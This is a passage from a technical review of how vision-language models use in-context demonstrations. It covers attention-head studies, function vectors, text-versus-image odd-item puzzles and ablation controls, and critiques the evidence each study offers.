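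This is close to what a visual induction head should do. However, the test had only 50 queries, so the 16-point drop amounts to eight answers, and the main results include no comparison with five randomly chosen heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows why that comparison matters. In GPT-2, a small text model, it found five heads whose removal did more harm than removing random heads or others from the same layer, but the harm was not reliably specific to the task. Huang, Roth and colleagues call the step from their small transformers to large models a "qualitative bridge".

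A model could also learn from demonstrations without finding a match. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads in text models with heads that carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task itself. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, found function-vector heads in OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with four demonstrations of one relation, such as "above", and inserted it into prompts whose demonstrations mixed several relations. For a few heads, this made the right answer more likely. Adding the combined output of these heads to a prompt without demonstrations also improved accuracy.

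A model that works this way could apply a rule to an image unlike any in the prompt. But the ability Fu and colleagues traced was modest. Four demonstrations raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 19.5% to 26.8% on artificial images, and from 39.9% to 57.7% on photographs of actions such as riding or carrying.

### The same puzzles as text and as images

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) studied a task in which one item in a group differs from the rest. The answer is either the odd item's colour or its shape, and the demonstrations indicate which. Each puzzle exists as a picture and as a sentence describing the same items. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

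| Model | Text, zero-shot | Text, 4 shots | Images, zero-shot | Images, 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.80 | 88.40 | 45.20 | 63.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.00 | 80.47 | 43.60 | 76.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.40 | 91.40 | 44.60 | 72.93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.00 | 89.67 | 48.00 | 78.80 |

Half of the puzzles ask about colour and half about shape, so a model that perceived every item correctly but always reported the colour would score 50%. The zero-shot scores are at or slightly below 50% in both formats.

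With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 25 points lower on images than on text, and Gemma-3-12B scored 18 points lower. The gap was smaller in the larger models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained slightly more from image demonstrations (32.5 points) than from text demonstrations (30.5). As in *TwinICL*, the query changes format along with the demonstrations, which may explain part of the gap.

The gains with images don't prove that models use the demonstration images, because the demonstrated answers reveal the rule. If the answers are "green", "red", "grey" and "blue", a model can infer that the puzzle is about colour without looking at the demonstration images. Models may fail to use this clue, though, as Qwen2-VL-7B mostly did on the similar odd-feature task in TrueMICL.

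Wang and Li sorted the errors into two kinds. In the first, the model reported the wrong attribute, such as "star" when the demonstrations were about colour. In the second, it reported the right attribute of the wrong item. Both kinds were more common with images.

### Labels and query attend in different layers

To find the cause, Wang and Li measured attention layer by layer. In the middle layers, each demonstration's label attended mainly to the relevant part of its own image; "grey", for example, attended to the one grey item. This focus faded in the later layers. The attention of the prompt's last token to the demonstrated labels and the matching image regions was close to zero in the middle layers and rose sharply only near the final layers.

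Wang and Li conclude that the models work out the rule in the middle layers but use the demonstrations only later, when that information has degraded. They checked the pattern on 50 questions about realistic images, marking the relevant regions by hand. In the middle layers, attention from the labels to these regions was three to nine times as strong as to the rest of the image.

The attention measurements support the timing better than the explanation. A label may attend to the object it names because the model is connecting a word with a picture, as it could with any caption, without representing a rule about odd items. The label also attended to the object whether or not the model then answered the query correctly. A good check would be to change a demonstrated answer to the colour of the majority. If the label then attended to the majority, the model would be matching words with objects.

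It is also unclear whether the information degrades. Attention determines what information a token receives in a given layer, but information from earlier layers stays in the token's representation unless later layers overwrite it. A label could stop attending to its image in the late layers and still carry information about it. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier to recover the odd item's position from the label's late-layer representation.

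### Making attention uniform

Wang and Li then intervened by spreading attention evenly over the image tokens, so that no part of a picture could stand out.

| Model | Zero-shot | 4 shots | 4 shots, uniform attention to images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.20 | 69.09 | 45.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.60 | 78.45 | 52.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.60 | 72.93 | 50.56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.00 | 78.62 | 0.0 |

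Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell almost exactly to its zero-shot level, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B lost 75 to 79% of their gains. Wang and Li take this as evidence that the gains depend on labels attending to the right regions in the middle layers.

The intervention is too broad to establish that. The description does not limit it to the middle layers or the demonstration images, so it may also have damaged the model's reading of the query. The scores fit either account, because a model that read the query well but chose between colour and shape at random would score about 50%, and so might one that inferred "colour" from the demonstrated answers but often misread the query. Sorting the errors again would help, since the first model would report the wrong attribute and the second would report the right attribute of the wrong item.

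Gemma-3-27B's score of zero suggests general damage to the model. Even a model that always answered "circle" would sometimes be right, so Gemma had probably stopped giving usable answers. Milder damage of the same kind could explain part of the drop in the other three models' scores.

The four-shot baselines also differ between the two tables, most clearly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 63.60% in one and 69.09% in the other. The 69.09% matches the score on a separate set of 290 queries that Wang and Li used to test a repair, while the zero-shot figures come from the first experiment, so the comparison with zero-shot probably mixes two sets of puzzles. A mismatch of five or six points cannot explain a fall of 24 points, but it makes the close agreement between 45.20% and 45.44% less meaningful.

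*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used better controls. It studied heads that attend from a question to the one relevant passage or image in prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Disabling such heads, 5% of Qwen3-VL-8B's total, lowered the model's score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered it to 32.2%, so more than a third of the first drop could come from general damage to the model.

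They also blocked only the path from the relevant evidence to the question and answer, leaving those heads otherwise intact, and retrieval still became much worse. The same design would suit the puzzles with odd items, where researchers could block attention from the demonstrated labels to their own images and leave all attention to the query image unchanged.

### A repair with small gains

If models use the demonstrations too late, directing the query's attention to the right regions should help. Wang and Li tested this with a method that changes attention while the model runs and needs no training:

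1. Find the layer in which the demonstrated labels focus most sharply on their own images.
2. Select the image tokens that receive more than 1.5 times the average attention there.
3. In later layers, multiply the query's attention to those tokens, usually by 2, and rescale so that the shares add up to 1.

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 69.09% to 70.17% on the odd-item puzzles and from 63.45% to 64.49% on the clock task. Across four models and four tasks, no gain exceeded about 1.1 points. On the hidden-operator task, each model gained one correct answer out of 290, or about a third of a point.

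The settings came partly from tests on the odd-item puzzles themselves. In one of these tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 68.97% with the best multiplier, below the unmodified model's 69.09% in the main comparison. The repair is therefore weak evidence that late use of the demonstrations causes the errors. DARA, which trains its attention factors on examples of the task, produced larger gains.

### Do models attend mainly to the text?

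In captioning experiments, *What do vision-language models see in the context?* tested seven models with blacked-out images and mapped the attention of five of them. It reached the more sceptical conclusion that text drives most of the models' in-context learning.

The attention maps for prompts with five demonstrations support this for some of the models. LLaVA-Next-Interleave put almost no attention on the demonstration images and more on their captions. The base version of Idefics2 attended to the last few images in its early layers and to the captions afterwards. The instruction-tuned version put little attention on the middle of the prompt after its first layer. When given demonstrations, its captions also scored about 20 CIDEr points lower than the base version's.

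The other two models do not fit this pattern. LLaVA v1.5 attended to images in its early layers and ignored the demonstrated captions, and its score fell to zero with eight or more demonstrations. InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B also focused on the images and ignored the captions, but it did worse with more demonstrations, and on two datasets it did better when the images were black. It evidently attended to the images without getting useful information from them.

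The choice of demonstrations also favoured text, because the study retrieved images that resembled the query, and their captions often described a similar scene. The captions were therefore the most convenient source, and a model's attention to them doesn't show that it would neglect images when only the images contained the answer.

### Why attention weights do not settle the question

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and Li also found that the last token of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's prompt attended far more to a typical text token in the demonstrations than to a typical image token, in every layer. But the label "grey" attended to its picture in the middle layers, so after that it may contain information from the picture. Attention to a text token can therefore be indirect use of an image, which a map that adds up attention to "text" and to "images" doesn't show.

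Attention to an image can also contribute little to a head's output, because the output depends on the tokens' value vectors as well as their attention weights. For example, if a head gives 60% of its attention to an image token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% to a text token whose value vector has length 2, the image token's contribution has length 0.06 and the text token's has length 0.2.

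Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, ranked attention heads in two ways in four open models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Each question mentioned an object, such as a zebra, that appeared in only one of the prompt's images. They first ranked the heads by how reliably they attended to that image. They then trained a small classifier for each head to identify the image from the head's output alone, and ranked the heads by the classifier's accuracy.

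On a separate set of natural photographs, the single best attention head picked the right image out of ten 79 to 84% of the time, against 57% for CLIP. However, only 35 to 47 of the 100 best heads by attention were also among the 100 best by output. Removing heads that ranked high on both lists harmed the models' answers most consistently. The effects of removing heads that ranked high on only one list were harder to distinguish from those of removing random heads.

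A head can therefore attend to the right image without passing on much of that image's content. Park and colleagues warn that amplifying attention may not help in such heads, which could be one reason Wang and Li's repair achieved so little.

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* found no substantial difference between the attention maps for original and black demonstration images. Such maps therefore cannot show whether the model uses the content of the images. Only changing the images, or blocking the path from them, and measuring the answers can show that. The Princeton masking experiment intervened in this way, but on the query image rather than the demonstration images.

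### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

Researchers can't repeat these experiments on GPT-4o or Gemini because OpenAI and Google don't give them access to the models' attention heads. Inferring the behaviour of closed models from open ones is risky even at equal prompt lengths. Park and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter models from different families shared 86 of their 100 best pointing heads, but both were built on the same language model. The closed models are built on different language models and may also be much larger. On the odd-item puzzles, the gap between text and images shrank from 25 to 4 points between the smaller and larger Qwen2.5-VL models.

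Which attention heads matter most also changes with prompt length. Li and colleagues found that only 60% of the top image-retrieval heads at 8,000 tokens were still among the top at 128,000, compared with 71% for text. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the heads that mattered only in long prompts tended to lie in later layers, and a study that used four demonstrations could miss them.

Heads found in shorter prompts can still matter in longer ones, though. When Li and colleagues disabled the heads found at 8,000 tokens, image retrieval accuracy in prompts of more than 100,000 tokens fell to 0%. That is below chance, so the drop may again partly reflect general damage to the model. Finding the image that a question describes is also a different task from finding labelled images that resemble a query.

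A longer prompt need not weaken a head that matches and copies. Suppose each label of the right class scores m points higher than every other label, and K classes are equally common. The right labels together then receive this share of the head's attention to labels:

> share = eᵐ / (eᵐ + K − 1)

The number of demonstrations cancels out. When m is 3 and there are ten classes, the share is 69% whether the prompt contains 10 demonstrations or 1,000. With 50 classes, it falls to 29%. Adding demonstrations of the same classes would raise the share if some of them were closer matches. In practice, attention to other tokens and errors over long distances could still reduce it.

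Researchers could run a direct test at this scale on open models, using the number-labelled prompts in *MMLongBench*. They would block attention from each number to its own image, compare the resulting loss with the loss from blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere, and repeat the comparison at several prompt lengths.
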